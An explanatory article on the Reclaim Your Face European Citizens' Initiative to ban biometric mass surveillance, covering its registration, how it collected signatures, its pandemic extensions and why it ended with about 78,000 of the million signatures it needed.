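# The Reclaim Your Face European Citizens' Initiative: registration, signature drive and outcome

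## What the initiative asked for and how it was registered

Reclaim Your Face is a campaign by European civil society groups that asked the European Union to ban biometric mass surveillance, meaning the indiscriminate use of facial recognition and similar technology on people in public places. Its petition closed on 1 August 2022 with about 78,000 of the one million signatures it needed, so the European Commission never had to answer it.

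The petition was a European Citizens' Initiative (ECI), a formal way for citizens to ask the European Commission to propose a law. The Lisbon Treaty introduced the procedure, and citizens have been able to use it since April 2012. The Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, amend and adopt them.

### How an ECI works

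*Regulation (EU) 2019/788 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), which has applied since January 2020, requires an ECI to be started by a "group of organisers" rather than an organisation. The group must consist of at least seven EU citizens who are old enough to vote in European Parliament elections and who between them live in at least seven member states. Members are jointly liable for damage from unlawful acts that they commit deliberately or with serious negligence in running the initiative. Two of them act as contact persons for the EU institutions. For Reclaim Your Face, these were Riccardo Coluccini and Diego Naranjo, head of policy at European Digital Rights (EDRi), a Brussels-based network of digital rights groups.

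The organisers first ask the Commission to register the initiative, which it does if the initiative is legally admissible. They cannot collect signatures before registration. They then choose a start date within six months and have twelve months from that date to gather signatures, officially called "statements of support" (the EU extended this period for Reclaim Your Face because of COVID-19). Each statement includes either the signatory's address and date of birth or the number of an identity document, depending on the signatory's country. If the organisers reach the required numbers, national authorities use these personal data to verify the statements after collection ends. The authorities have three months to do this and may check random samples. After receiving the authorities' certificates, the organisers have another three months to submit the initiative to the Commission. If the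 numbers fall short, the Commission closes the initiative and publishes a notice.

The required numbers consist of two separate conditions. An initiative needs one million signatures in total, and it also needs a minimum number, the national threshold, in at least seven countries, which is a quarter of the 27 member states rounded up. The threshold comes from a simple product:

national threshold = the country's seats in the European Parliament × all seats in the European Parliament

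Parliament had 705 members when the Commission registered this initiative. The total rose to 720 in July 2024, according to the European Commission's *New minimum numbers of valid signatures per Member State for ECIs* (2024). Germany held 96 seats, so its signature threshold was 96 × 705 = 67,680. Malta held six, so its threshold was 4,230. A signature counts towards the signatory's country of nationality, wherever that person lives.

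An initiative can meet one condition and still fall far short of the other. A million signatures from Germany alone would fail the country test. The European Commission's *Minimum numbers of signatories for initiatives registered on or after 16/07/2024* lists each country's threshold, including those for earlier periods. The seven lowest, for Cyprus, Luxembourg, Malta, Estonia, Latvia, Slovenia and Lithuania, add up to 36,660 signatures, so an initiative could pass the country test with less than 4 per cent of the signatures it needs overall.

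If the initiative had succeeded, the Commission would have had to meet the organisers within a month of submission and publish a formal reply within six months of announcing the valid initiative. Parliament would have held a public hearing between the meeting and the reply. In the reply, the Commission must give its legal and political conclusions, the action it intends to take, "if any", and its reasons, but it does not have to propose a law.

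### The coalition and the practices it opposed

The idea of a ban predates the campaign. In May 2020 EDRi published a policy paper by Jakubowska and Naranjo (2020), *Ban Biometric Mass Surveillance*, which counted at least 15 European countries where authorities or companies had experimented with facial recognition or similar tools in public spaces in ways that lead to mass surveillance. The public campaign followed on 12 November 2020, the date in EDRi's *Campaign “Reclaim Your Face” calls for a Ban on Biometric Mass Surveillance* (2020). Twelve organisations launched it. The launch statement by Reclaim Your Face names EDRi itself, Access Now, Privacy International and ARTICLE 19, along with eight groups rooted in single countries:

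- Czechia: Iuridicum Remedium
- France: La Quadrature du Net
- Germany: Chaos Computer Club
- Greece: Homo Digitalis
- Italy: Hermes Center
- Netherlands: Bits of Freedom
- Poland: Panoptykon Foundation
- Serbia: SHARE Foundation

Serbia is outside the EU, so its citizens could campaign for the initiative but not sign it. By 11 January 2021, when EDRi (2021) announced the registration, the coalition had grown to 22 groups.

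EU law defines biometric data as personal data that result from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and make it possible to identify that person uniquely. Faces and fingerprints are the usual examples, but a voice or a way of walking can serve too. EDRi's *New ECI calls Europeans to stand together* (2021) describes biometric mass surveillance as the blanket capture of such data from everyone who passes through a park, a train station or a shop. An ordinary security camera records what happens at one spot, but software that matches faces to identities also lets the operator identify the people in the footage and follow them across many cameras. This method is almost inherently indiscriminate. Jakubowska and Naranjo give the example of police looking for known offenders at a football match, where the system has to capture members of the crowd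 as well to find the few people on a watchlist.

The campaign's best-known example was the Italian city of Como. According to EDRi's launch article, the city installed and tested a facial recognition system for months with little transparency and no clear legal framework. Hermes Center worked on an investigation of the system for *Wired Italia*, and documents from freedom of information requests showed that private companies, particularly Huawei, had helped push for it. The Italian data protection authority asked the city to switch it off. Jakubowska and Naranjo report that an administrative court in Marseille, France, found in 2020 that facial recognition in two schools violated fundamental rights.

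These cases can support either side. In both, a regulator or a court intervened under existing law, which suggests that the law already had some force. Margrethe Vestager, then the Commissioner responsible for digital policy, took roughly that position. In late November 2020, EDRi's *10,000 people demand a ban on biometric mass surveillance* (2020) reported her view that the EU needed no additional regulation of biometrics. The campaign answered that case-by-case enforcement had become a game of "whack-a-mole" and said that Italian authorities were already trying to reproduce the Como system in other cities. The organisers wanted a rule that would settle the matter before anyone installed the cameras.

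### The text of the demand

Reclaim Your Face's *Why a European Citizens' Initiative?* gives the wording that people signed and an annex explaining it. The objectives begin with a fairly broad request for the Commission to "strictly regulate" biometric technologies to avoid undue interference with fundamental rights. This is followed by a specific demand for a prohibition, in law and in practice, of "indiscriminate or arbitrarily-targeted uses of biometrics which can lead to unlawful mass surveillance".

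The prohibition was to cover private companies as well as public bodies, and to extend to development, deployment and use, including trials, which is how several of the European systems had started. Under the annex, it would apply in public or publicly accessible spaces, "including online". In EDRi's earlier paper, such spaces included privately owned ones like shopping centres and stadiums. The ban was to go beyond facial recognition and cover biometric identification, profiling and "related processing or capture". The annex also included an objection to systems that purportedly predict emotions or behaviour, on the ground that they have no reliable scientific foundation. The ban was never aimed at personal uses such as unlocking one's own phone with a fingerprint, which Jakubowska and Naranjo had expressly left aside.

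The text is less clear about how absolute the ban would be. The objectives forbid these systems "insofar as they can lead to unnecessary or disproportionate interference" with people's rights, so a government could argue that its own system does not do this. The annex leaves much less room for that argument because it treats biometric identification in public spaces as inherently unnecessary and disproportionate. Under the two texts together, the ban would be categorical, but the legislator would still have to define which systems it covers.

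The organisers also had to explain why existing law, which looks strict on paper, was not enough. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, in principle forbids processing biometric data to identify a person. The Law Enforcement Directive (LED), which covers police and criminal justice, allows such processing only where it is strictly necessary and authorised by EU or national law. In the annex, the organisers accepted these principles but objected that they are "subject to broad exceptions". Under the GDPR, a "substantial public interest" can justify processing. The LED, they argued, leaves member states free to pass national laws permitting uses that amount to mass surveillance.

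Jakubowska and Naranjo had also argued that consent, another exception in the GDPR, makes little sense in a public square, where a passer-by has no real chance to refuse. They found the boundary between the two laws unclear, for example when police scan a football crowd for people on a watchlist. They added that many national data protection authorities lacked the money and political backing to enforce either law.

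The same paper maintains that biometric mass surveillance is already unlawful because it violates the essence of rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which is in tension with the case for a new law. If so, part of the problem is enforcement, and a new prohibition would not by itself give a regulator more staff. The annex's answer is that courts and regulators had struck down individual systems but would benefit from greater certainty about which uses are impermissible, and that without action national governments might legalise the practice. That is a reasonable argument for an explicit ban, though it rests more on the vagueness and uneven application of the existing rules than on the absence of any rule.

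The annex also cites a survey by the EU's Fundamental Rights Agency, saying that 83 per cent of Europeans opposed sharing their facial data with authorities and 94 per cent opposed sharing it with private entities. These figures show reluctance to share one's own data, but they do not measure support for a ban on cameras in public places or willingness to sign an initiative for one.

The organisers also wanted a separate law because of the Commission's own plan for artificial intelligence, which later became the AI Act. In a white paper of February 2020, the Commission had proposed to treat remote biometric identification as "high risk" and subject it to mandatory checks, which implies that it would be allowed under conditions. The organisers thought that a proper look at fundamental rights would have shown such uses to be disproportionate. They attached a draft legal act to their request,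 and *Civil Society’s Call to the European Commission*, an article on the website AI Regulation, quotes from it. In the draft, they welcomed the coming AI legislation as an opportunity but called for "a targeted and binding legislative proposal" with explicit red lines for the most harmful uses.

### From request to registration

The organisers submitted their request on 15 October 2020, four weeks before the campaign's public launch. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 7.1.2021 on the request for registration* (2021), numbered C(2021) 32, describes what followed.

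On 11 November 2020, the day before the launch, the Commission told the organisers that it could not register the initiative in full. As well as requesting a new law, the first version had asked the Commission to adopt a recommendation, launch infringement procedures (legal action against member states that break EU law) and carry out comprehensive research. EDRi's May 2020 paper had made requests similar to the last two, calling for infringement proceedings where necessary and a full study of biometric systems across the EU.

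The Commission can do all three, but Article 6(3)(c) of the ECI regulation bars full registration if any part of an initiative manifestly falls outside the Commission's power to propose EU legal acts. An ECI can ask only for a legislative proposal. Citizens who want the Commission to enforce an existing law, or to find out how often governments break it, have to use another channel.

A two-stage procedure let the organisers correct their text. When an initiative fails only this condition, the Commission must explain the problem within a month of the request. The organisers then have two months to amend their text, keep it as it is, or withdraw it, and the Commission takes its final decision within a month of hearing from them. If the organisers had kept the first version, the Commission could have registered it in part, as long as its main objectives were within the Commission's powers. The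 campaign would then have had to tell every potential signatory which part their signature covered.

They chose to amend, and submitted the new version on 7 December 2020. The Commission registered it on 7 January 2021, the last day of its one-month limit. (The AI Regulation article gives 7 December as the date of registration, but that is the date of the amended text.) The whole process took twelve weeks. Such amendments were fairly common. According to the European Commission's *Report on the application of Regulation (EU) 2019/788* (2023), eight of the 37 initiatives that the Commission registered between 2020 and late 2023 were registered in full because of the two-stage procedure.

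The amendment removed the request for infringement procedures, the only item aimed directly at enforcing existing law, even though much of the organisers' evidence concerned poor enforcement. After 7 December the initiative could only ask for new legislation.

To register the amended text, the Commission had to be satisfied that the EU treaties did not manifestly rule out such a law. It named two provisions of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union that could serve as a legal basis. Article 16(2) allows the EU to make rules on the processing of personal data by EU bodies, and by member states when they act within the scope of EU law. Article 114 allows the EU to harmonise national laws to support the internal market. The Commission wrote that a proposal could rest on either article or both, depending on whether it would ban the use of biometrics or strictly regulate it.

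This was the most valuable part of the decision for the campaign. EDRi's *ReclaimYourFace activates the public and civil society to ban biometric mass surveillance* (2021) reports that many politicians and analysts had said a ban lay outside the EU's competences. EDRi took the registration as recognition that the EU did have the power to act. That reading is largely fair, since the Commission named the treaty articles. But the legal test is lenient, excluding only what *manifestly* falls outside the Commission's powers. It leaves open how far a ban could reach, for instance into national security, which member states regard as their own responsibility.

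The initiative met the other conditions for registration. The Commission found that the group of organisers had provided proof of its composition, and that the initiative was not abusive, frivolous or contrary to the values of the Union.

### The four accompanying measures

The annex ended with four measures that the organisers thought would make a new law more effective. The Commission held that all four fell outside the registration because the organisers had not asked for a legal act on any of them. It did not require the organisers to delete them, and added that it could take some of the ideas into account if it ever thought a law in this area appropriate.

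| Measure in the annex | What the Commission said it could consider |
|---|---|
| Guidance to member states on implementing the law, to prevent national discretion over uses that unduly restrict rights | The need for guidance on implementation |
| An end to Commission funding for research and development of biometric mass surveillance technology | Not mentioned |
| A duty on member states to disclose any such technology to their data protection authority, which would assess it in advance | The involvement of data protection authorities in applying the law |
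| Use of the *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, by the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, as the legal basis for regulating the funding of biometric technologies | The content and principles of the guidelines |

The Commission's list does not include the halt to funding, the measure that most directly concerned the Commission's own budget. The Commission also weakened two of the ideas it included. "Involvement" of data protection authorities could mean much less than a check before any system goes live, and the principles of an ethics document are much less binding than a legal basis for funding decisions.

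### What registration left undecided

Registration settled only whether the initiative was admissible, as Wahl (2021) pointed out at the time in *Commission Admits Initiative against Biometric Mass Surveillance*. In its press release of 7 January 2021, *European Citizens' Initiative*, the European Commission said it had not yet analysed the substance. It had taken no view on whether the practices in Como or Marseille amounted to mass surveillance, whether the exceptions in the GDPR and the LED were too broad, or whether a ban would be better than regulation. Registration was also common, as the Commission had registered 76 initiatives and refused 26 by that date.

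The organisers had to start collecting signatures within six months, by 7 July 2021. Even if they had collected a million, the Commission could have refused the request, as long as it gave its reasons.

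## How signatures were collected, February 2021 to August 2022

### An early start

The organisers began collecting signatures on 17 February 2021, 41 days after registration, although they could have waited until 7 July. They could hardly have started much sooner, because they wanted to run their own signature website and the European Union's ECI regulation required a national authority to certify it first. They could apply only after registration, and the authority then had up to a month to issue the certificate. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) issued theirs on 11 February, according to its *Certificates issued*. The organisers also had to give the Commission ten working days' notice of the start date, so they must have given the date about a week before they had the certificate, and would have had to postpone if BSI had found a fault.

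The campaign had a political reason to hurry, as the Commission was preparing its proposal for AI legislation, which it published in April 2021. If the campaign had opened in July, the draft would already have been finished. The launch announcement, Reclaim Your Face's *New petition calls Europeans to unite for their future*, presented the initiative in the context of the coming legislation. EDRi's *ECI* also complains that corporate lobbyists had dominated the debate on facial recognition, and that the Commission had called for a broad public discussion without making it happen.

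The February start was much less convenient for gathering signatures. The organisers could not pause the twelve-month collection period once it had begun, and much of Europe was under lockdown. They had an online form but no paper one. The coalition had grown from 22 groups in January to 40 at the launch, but many of its eventual members had yet to join. Even in August 2021, the campaign's homepage existed in only 15 languages, while the EU has 24 official ones. A summer start would have given the organisers time to fix some of this, but they would have missed the period when the Commission was still writing its proposal.

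### The signature website

Reclaim Your Face collected online signatures through an individual online collection system and hired a contractor, FTSQ, to host the form. Organisers who chose this kind of system had to arrange it themselves and have it certified in the country that would hold the data. The campaign could instead have used the Commission's central system, which was free, stored the data on the Commission's servers, came with the correct forms and let organisers upload paper signatures.

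The main attraction was control over how the site handled personal data. EDRi's *Who, What, Why?*, a guide for supporters from August 2021, promises the highest standard of privacy that an ECI can give and describes what happened to a signature:

1. The signatory's browser sent the data to FTSQ over an encrypted connection.
2. A captcha, a test to keep out automated programs, checked that a human was signing. The organisers used a commercial product, hCaptcha, but FTSQ ran it through an intermediate server so that hCaptcha's operators could not see who was signing.
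3. FTSQ's system encrypted the data when they reached its database, which was in Germany.
4. Only designated members of the organising committee had a key. They were to use it solely to transfer the signatures for verification by national authorities.

As a result, EDRi could not check whether a particular person's signature was in the database. The design still required some trust, because the data was encrypted in the database only after it reached the contractor, and the limits on using the keys were "organisational safeguards", which depended on the key holders following the rules.

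BSI's certificate gave signatories some independent assurance. The regulation requires an individual system to let only natural persons sign, display information that matches the official register, ask for the legally required data, and collect and store that data securely. EDRi told supporters that BSI had checked the system on behalf of the Commission, but BSI was acting as the competent German authority, whose certificate the other member states had to recognise. BSI also notes that a certificate does not endorse or guarantee the system.

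To run a separate system, EDRi had to find and pay a contractor. Its head of policy, the post Naranjo held, became the data controller, the person legally answerable for handling the signatories' data. With the central system, the Commission would have been the controller for processing on its own platform. Reclaim Your Face declared funding of €46,786 between October 2020 and August 2021, of which €2,000 came from Digitalcourage, a German digital rights group, and the rest from EDRi. The declaration does not break down the spending, so the cost of the website is unclear.

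Few later campaigns could make the same choice, because the EU ended the option for initiatives registered after 2022. BSI certified 17 systems under the previous ECI regulation and lists only two under the current one, those of the Reclaim Your Face and "Freedom to share" initiatives.

### What a signatory had to enter

Signing took longer than signing an ordinary internet petition. Signatories first selected their nationality, which determined the rest of the form, and gave their full first and family names. The other fields depended on what each member state had chosen to require:

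| Nationality | Further data required |
|---|---|
| Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Slovakia | Full postal address and date of birth |
| The other 18 member states, among them Italy, Poland and Spain | A personal identification number or identity document number, and its type |

Germans had to enter a street address and date of birth, while Italians needed an identity document to hand. The language of the page did not affect these requirements, so a Finn could sign on the English page as long as the form showed Finnish nationality. Signatories also had to confirm that they had not already supported the initiative.

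Signatories could leave an email address in a separate step to receive news about the campaign. The regulation allows organisers to ask for one only with explicit consent, and they must process it separately from the statement of support.

These requirements were awkward for a campaign against excessive data collection. EDRi explained that it could not change them, because national authorities needed the data to check that signatories were EU citizens of voting age. The same regulation barred the organisers from requiring any more data. They had to destroy the statements within 21 months of the start of collection, a deadline that the pandemic extensions moved from November 2022 to early May 2023. According to Reclaim Your Face's *Privacy Policy*, the organisers have permanently deleted all the signatures and sent none to the Commission.

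### Who could not sign

Only EU citizens could sign, wherever they lived. This excluded residents without EU citizenship, even those who had lived in the EU for decades, and among them were some of the people the campaign considered most exposed to surveillance. In its launch announcement, the campaign accused the Italian authorities of using the system in Como to target migrant communities. Signatories also had to be old enough to vote in European elections, which meant 18 in most countries and 16 or 17 in a few.

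Germans living abroad also needed to have registered their current permanent residence with the responsible German embassy or consulate for their signatures to count. EDRi's guide describes this as a rule for Germans outside the EU, but the official form applies it to Germans living anywhere outside Germany. A German in Vienna or Paris who relied on the guide could therefore have given an invalid signature.

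The identity requirements could also prevent eligible citizens from signing if they lacked a fixed address or a suitable document. EDRi called the citizenship and age restrictions unfair. It had asked the EU institutions to open the procedure to all residents and to find ways for undocumented people to take part.

### Newsletters, posts and street collection

The organisers decided not to buy targeted advertising on social media, so they depended on other groups to publicise the campaign. In a guide for potential partners, Reclaim Your Face (2021) invited organisations and individuals to become "amplification partners" and share the campaign's material. Groups with no particular focus on technology also joined, including Football Supporters Europe, the LGBTQ+ organisation All Out and the trade union federation UNI Europa. Their newsletters and posts could reach people who did not follow digital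 rights.

By the end, according to Reclaim Your Face's *Goodbye ECI, hello AI Act negotiations!* (2022), the coalition had 76 organisations from 20 member states, which together represented over half a million supporters. The campaign had started with twelve groups. Even if no supporter belonged to two organisations and all were eligible to sign, they could have supplied only about half the signatures needed. The campaign writes that partners or their supporters reached every signatory directly, through posts, newsletters or conversations in the street. The organisers could not have known this about each person, but it is broadly consistent with their having bought no targeted advertising.

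Until 2 July 2021, people could sign only through the website. From then on, they could also download a form, fill it in and return it by email, preferably encrypted, or by post to EDRi's office in Brussels. EDRi kept paper forms from Belgium in a locked cabinet there. Forms from other countries, and those that arrived by email, went onto secure servers in the Netherlands.

Volunteers collecting signatures on paper needed a separate form for each nationality. Reclaim Your Face's *Statement of Support Form for the European Citizens' Initiative*, in the version for Irish citizens, has columns for names, full address, date of birth, date and signature. Reclaim Your Face's *Sign the ECI on paper* warns that using the form for one's country of residence instead of one's nationality would invalidate the signature.

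Some partners were already holding collection events in August 2021, where local restrictions allowed, but the larger effort came in 2022. In *Join our bootcamp and Reclaim Your Face*, Luna Sanz, EDRi's campaigns officer, invited volunteers to apply by 22 February for a training course. Those who completed it could win a trip to Brussels. The campaign trained over 80 people from more than seven countries in the issues around biometric surveillance, the data protection rules for an ECI and how to approach strangers. Activists collected paper signatures in Portugal, Italy, Germany, Czechia and Greece.

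Much of this activity took place in the last few months. In May 2022, the Italian partners held a week of actions, collecting signatures in Milan, Turin and Rome. That same month, Homo Digitalis collected signatures in the streets of Athens, and the Czech group Iuridicum Remedium spoke to passers-by in Prague. Between April and July, Iuridicum Remedium also promoted the campaign at five festivals and at screenings of its film *Digital Dissidents*.

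At an event of the European Citizens' Initiative Forum, the Commission's advice platform for organisers, Olga Kikou, who had managed the successful initiative "End the Cage Age", stressed the value of street stands where pedestrians could sign on the spot. She also recommended brochures, because most passers-by will not stop to talk but may sign online later, but she cautioned that stands across many cities require many volunteers. Eighty people would each have had to collect 1,250 signatures to supply a tenth of the million. The training was probably more useful for building local groups and starting conversations than for reaching the total.

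### How twelve months became seventeen and a half

Under the ordinary rules, collection would have ended on 16 February 2022, before applications for the volunteer course closed. The extra time came from a temporary law, *Regulation (EU) 2020/1042 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020). It gave six more months to initiatives that were already collecting signatures when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. For later periods, the Commission could grant further three-month extensions, up to a total collection period of 24 months.

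The Commission could grant a further extension if COVID-19 restrictions substantially hampered organisers' ability to collect signatures on paper and inform the public. The restrictions had to be in force in at least a quarter of the member states (seven of the 27) or in states with more than 35 per cent of the EU's population. The test concerned general conditions in Europe, so organisers did not have to prove that they had lost signatures. Reclaim Your Face benefited from this because it had no paper form when the Commission granted its two extensions.

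The first extension came two days after the launch. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 19.2.2021* (2021), published as Decision 2021/360, reports that five member states had national confinement measures on 1 February and eleven had local ones. The Commission found that both conditions for an extension were met and gave initiatives already collecting on 1 February three more months. Those that started between then and 19 February, including Reclaim Your Face, all had until 1 May 2022.

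By late April the situation had barely improved. Seven countries reported national confinement and twelve reported local measures, so the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/944* (2021), adopted on 3 June, added three months for eligible initiatives that were collecting on 1 May. For Reclaim Your Face, the dates worked out as follows:

| Basis | Last day of collection | Days added |
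|---|---|---|
| Ordinary twelve months from 17 February 2021 | 16 February 2022 | n/a |
| Decision of 19 February 2021 | 1 May 2022 | 74 |
| Decision of 3 June 2021 | 1 August 2022 | 92 |

Together, the two decisions added 166 days to the original 365. The total of 531 days is about 17.5 months.

The start date determined which extensions the organisers received. If they had opened the form three days later, on 20 February, the February decision would not have covered them. Their twelve months would have ended on 19 February 2022, and the June decision would have extended the period only to about 19 May, 74 days before their actual deadline. If they had waited until their last permitted date in July, neither decision would have applied.

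The organisers probably got the extra time more by luck than by planning. The Commission had granted a similar extension in December 2020, so they may have hoped for another, but in their launch announcement they still gave themselves only a year. The second extension helped street work more, because without it collection would have closed on 1 May 2022, before the actions in Milan, Prague and Athens.

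Other campaigns also received extra time. According to the European Commission's *Further extension granted to six citizens' initiatives due to the COVID-19 pandemic* (2021), twelve initiatives with extended periods were still collecting signatures in June 2021: the six in that month's decision and six that had already received the maximum of twelve extra months. Three of the initiatives extended during the pandemic reached the required thresholds.

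## The final count, the national thresholds and the reasons for the shortfall

### The total

Reclaim Your Face finished with 78,092 signatures, 7.8 per cent of the million it needed. The campaign's *How do we make a change?* gives this figure, as does *Ongoing ECIs* (2026), a list of registered initiatives on the independent website citizens-initiative.eu. Both may have taken it from the same counter, so their agreement is only weak confirmation.

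The organisers also published rounded figures. On the last day of collection, Reclaim Your Face reported "almost 80 thousand" signatures, which is consistent with the exact figure. EDRi's *Looking back at 2022* (2023) put the total at "over 80 000", which is higher than the exact figure. EDRi may have added paper forms that the website's counter missed, but it was probably rounding up, since it also described the coalition as "nearly 100 organisations" when the campaign had counted 76 in August. The exact figure is the best supported, and a difference of 2,000 would not have changed the outcome.

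The campaign had also run an ordinary petition before the ECI opened, but those signatures could not count towards the ECI. *#ReclaimYourFace* (2020), a notice from the American privacy group EPIC, mentions over 5,000 petition signatures in November 2020.

National authorities never verified the 78,092 signatures, and nobody can now because the organisers have deleted them. The valid total would almost certainly have been lower, since authorities reject signatures that are duplicated, contain inconsistent data or come from people they cannot identify. According to PAN Europe's *EU Commission gives green light*, 89 per cent of the 1.18 million signatures for the initiative "Save Bees and Farmers" were valid. At the same rate, Reclaim Your Face would have had about 69,500 valid signatures.

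### A fast start and a long tail

The initiative had over 43,500 signatures in April 2021, shortly before the Commission published its AI proposal on 21 April, according to Biometric Update's *European privacy advocates urge biometric surveillance prohibition as EC considers AI legislation*. ActuIA, a French publication on artificial intelligence, reported 54,000 around the time of a Commission event in early June. By 15 December the total was almost 65,000, according to EDRi's *Reclaim Your Face impact in 2021* (2021).

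| Date of count | Total | Approximate daily average since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | over 43,500 | 700 to 1,000 |
| Early June 2021 | 54,000 | 160 to 230 |
| 15 December 2021 | almost 65,000 | 57 |
| 1 August 2022 | 78,092 | 57 |

The ranges in the first two rows allow for the uncertain day of the April count. The campaign needed about 1,880 signatures a day to collect a million in 531 days, but it averaged 147. More than half of the final total arrived in the first nine weeks, when the daily average was still less than half the necessary rate.

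The pandemic extension cannot have added much more than 13,000 signatures. Without it, collection would have ended on 16 February 2022, and the campaign already had almost 65,000 signatures two months before that date. Some of the later signatures must also have arrived before the extension began. If they came in at a steady pace, the extra 166 days brought in about 9,500, which means that 45 per cent more time produced roughly 14 per cent more signatures.

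The street collection of spring 2022 did not raise the average signing rate above the previous autumn's. It may have stopped the rate from falling further, or produced a short peak that does not show in a seven-month average.

### The national thresholds

Reclaim Your Face had to reach the national signature threshold in seven countries. It collected the most signatures in Germany, where it reported almost 30,000, about 44 per cent of the 67,680 it needed there.

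The 26 countries other than Germany together supplied roughly 48,000 signatures. France needed 55,695 and Italy 53,580, both more than that total, so the campaign missed both thresholds. Spain needed 41,595 and could have passed only by supplying nearly all of the 48,000, which is very unlikely because activists were also collecting in Italy, Greece, Portugal and Czechia.

The results for the smaller countries are unknown. During the collection period, EDRi directed supporters to a chart of each country's progress, but the counter on the campaign's website now shows zero. Luxembourg, Malta and Cyprus each needed only 4,230 signatures, and one or more small countries may have met their thresholds. In theory, 48,000 signatures could have met the thresholds of the eight smallest countries.

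It is very unlikely that any country other than Germany reached its threshold. Each threshold is the country's number of seats in the European Parliament multiplied by 705, so the 27 thresholds add up to 497,025, or 429,345 without Germany. The signatures from outside Germany come to 11 per cent of that second total, so a country would have needed about nine times the average number of signatures relative to its threshold to pass.

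### Other initiatives

Most initiatives fell short of a million signatures. By the campaign's own count, six of about 90 had succeeded when collection closed in August 2022. Reclaim Your Face's total was also fairly ordinary among the failures. The citizens-initiative.eu list gives totals for thirteen initiatives that ran to a deadline between January 2022 and February 2023, and Reclaim Your Face ranks seventh. Two passed a million, four collected between 250,000 and 280,000, and the next one below Reclaim Your Face had 8,780.

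The European Commission's *Annexes to COM(2023)787* (2023), part of its review of the ECI rules, groups closed initiatives by the number of signatures they collected. Reclaim Your Face falls in the band from 50,000 to 99,999. Thirteen other initiatives collected fewer than 10,000.

Successful initiatives have since become less rare. By February 2026, the European Commission had counted 14, with a total of 17.8 million verified signatures, an average of about 1.27 million each. Five of the 14 concern the treatment of animals. One, "Stop Destroying Videogames", concerns a digital product, and none concerns surveillance.

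The most useful comparison is with "Right to Cure", which called for COVID-19 vaccines and treatments to be available to everyone free of charge (Autism-Europe, *European Citizens' Initiative launched for a freely accessible COVID-19 vaccine for all*). It had the same final deadline and identity data rules as Reclaim Your Face and slightly less declared funding, but collected 254,027 signatures, more than three times as many as Reclaim Your Face.

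Right to Cure may have had more time to collect signatures than Reclaim Your Face. The European Commission's *New initiative registered* (2020) dates its registration to 21 August 2020, and its organisers had up to six months after that to start. But even if they had started on the day of registration, they would have averaged about 360 signatures a day, more than twice the rate of Reclaim Your Face. The obstacles that the two campaigns shared therefore do not explain the gap between them, though they may help to explain why both ended so far below a million.

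### A small audience and no advertising

The best-supported explanation for the shortfall is that the campaign did not reach far beyond people who already followed its member groups. The running totals fit this explanation well. Signatures came quickly in the first weeks, when the partners could alert their existing supporters, and then very slowly.

In the Commission's 2023 survey, organisers of other initiatives said that four things had helped them collect signatures: support from NGOs, large signature platforms such as Avaaz, WeMove and Campact, influencers, and coverage in national and EU media. Reclaim Your Face had support from many NGOs, including Amnesty International, and some press coverage, but its list of partners includes none of these three platforms.

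"Save Cruelty Free Cosmetics" could reach a much wider audience than Reclaim Your Face. Five animal protection groups launched it in August 2021, and it closed a month after Reclaim Your Face. Eurogroup for Animals' *End animal testing European Citizens' Initiative validated with over 1.2 million signatures* credits the support of The Body Shop, Dove and hundreds of celebrities, including Paul McCartney. These backers could speak to millions of people with no particular interest in EU petitions.

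Limited planning may also have contributed to the shortfall. The organisers of the successful "End the Cage Age" initiative set a signature target for each member state and finished their preparations before registration, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum (2021). Reclaim Your Face had cut its preparation short to influence the Commission's AI proposal. But even with better preparation, it would have needed thirteen times as many signatures as it collected to reach the required total.

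The organisers attributed the shortfall to their refusal to buy targeted advertising on social media. They regarded such advertising as a form of surveillance, so using it would have contradicted their campaign. EDRi called the policy an "extra disadvantage" and said it made collecting signatures considerably harder.

On closing day the campaign wrote, without giving a source, that all six successful initiatives had used targeted advertising. A year earlier EDRi had said only that "most other ECIs" did so. The claim may be true, but advertising cannot have been essential in every case. "Stop Vivisection", one of the six, declared €23,651 in funding and finished with over 1.3 million signatures, so paid advertisements are unlikely to have produced most of them. A later successful initiative, "Ban on conversion practices in the European Union", declared no funding. Organisers only have to declare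 contributions above €500 per sponsor, so small donations could have paid for some advertising.

Better evidence that advertising can rescue a slow campaign comes from "End the Slaughter Age", an initiative against the slaughter of animals. It had fewer than 20,000 signatures with six months left, according to Plant Based News' *End the Slaughter Age*. It then paid for advertisements and closed in June 2023 with 844,650. Reclaim Your Face had been in a much better position in December 2021, with almost 65,000 signatures and seven and a half months left. Plant Based News sold the advertising, and its account does not establish how many signatures resulted from it, but a rise of more than 800,000 in six months is hard to explain by newsletters alone.

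End the Slaughter Age declared €565,202 in funding, or about 67 cents for each signature. At that price, the 922,000 signatures that Reclaim Your Face lacked would have cost around €617,000, thirteen times its declared funding. The estimate is crude because the first signatures are usually the cheapest, but it suggests that a change of policy on advertising would have achieved little without much more money.

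### The subject and public awareness

The campaign's subject probably held it back, though this is harder to test. The Commission lists "the public appeal and nature of the topic" among the causes of low totals. In 2021 the price and supply of vaccines affected almost everyone, while many Europeans had never knowingly passed a facial recognition camera. That could account for much of Right to Cure's lead. But the two campaigns also had different partners and signature websites, and it is unclear whether Right to Cure bought advertising.

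The videogames campaign collected over 1.4 million signatures, so a digital subject does not prevent an initiative from succeeding. Fast starts are also fairly common among digital initiatives. "Stop Killing The Internet", which opposes digital identity and age checks, had 56,823 signatures by 15 October 2026, roughly seven weeks after it opened. Reclaim Your Face began at a similar pace.

Many people did not know that ECIs existed. EU opinion surveys found that 41 per cent of citizens were aware of them in 2021 and 64 per cent in 2023. Citizens told the Commission that lack of awareness was their main reason for never having supported one. Every initiative faced this problem, but it was worse for a campaign that had few ways to reach strangers.

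### Reluctance to give identity data

Organisers often told the Commission that citizens did not want to provide the personal data needed to sign, but only a small number of the citizens surveyed said they were unwilling to do so. Most people who had signed through the Commission's system felt confident about its security, although 17 per cent of respondents rated their confidence below five out of ten. These respondents had mostly completed the signing process, so little can be concluded from their answers about people who gave up.

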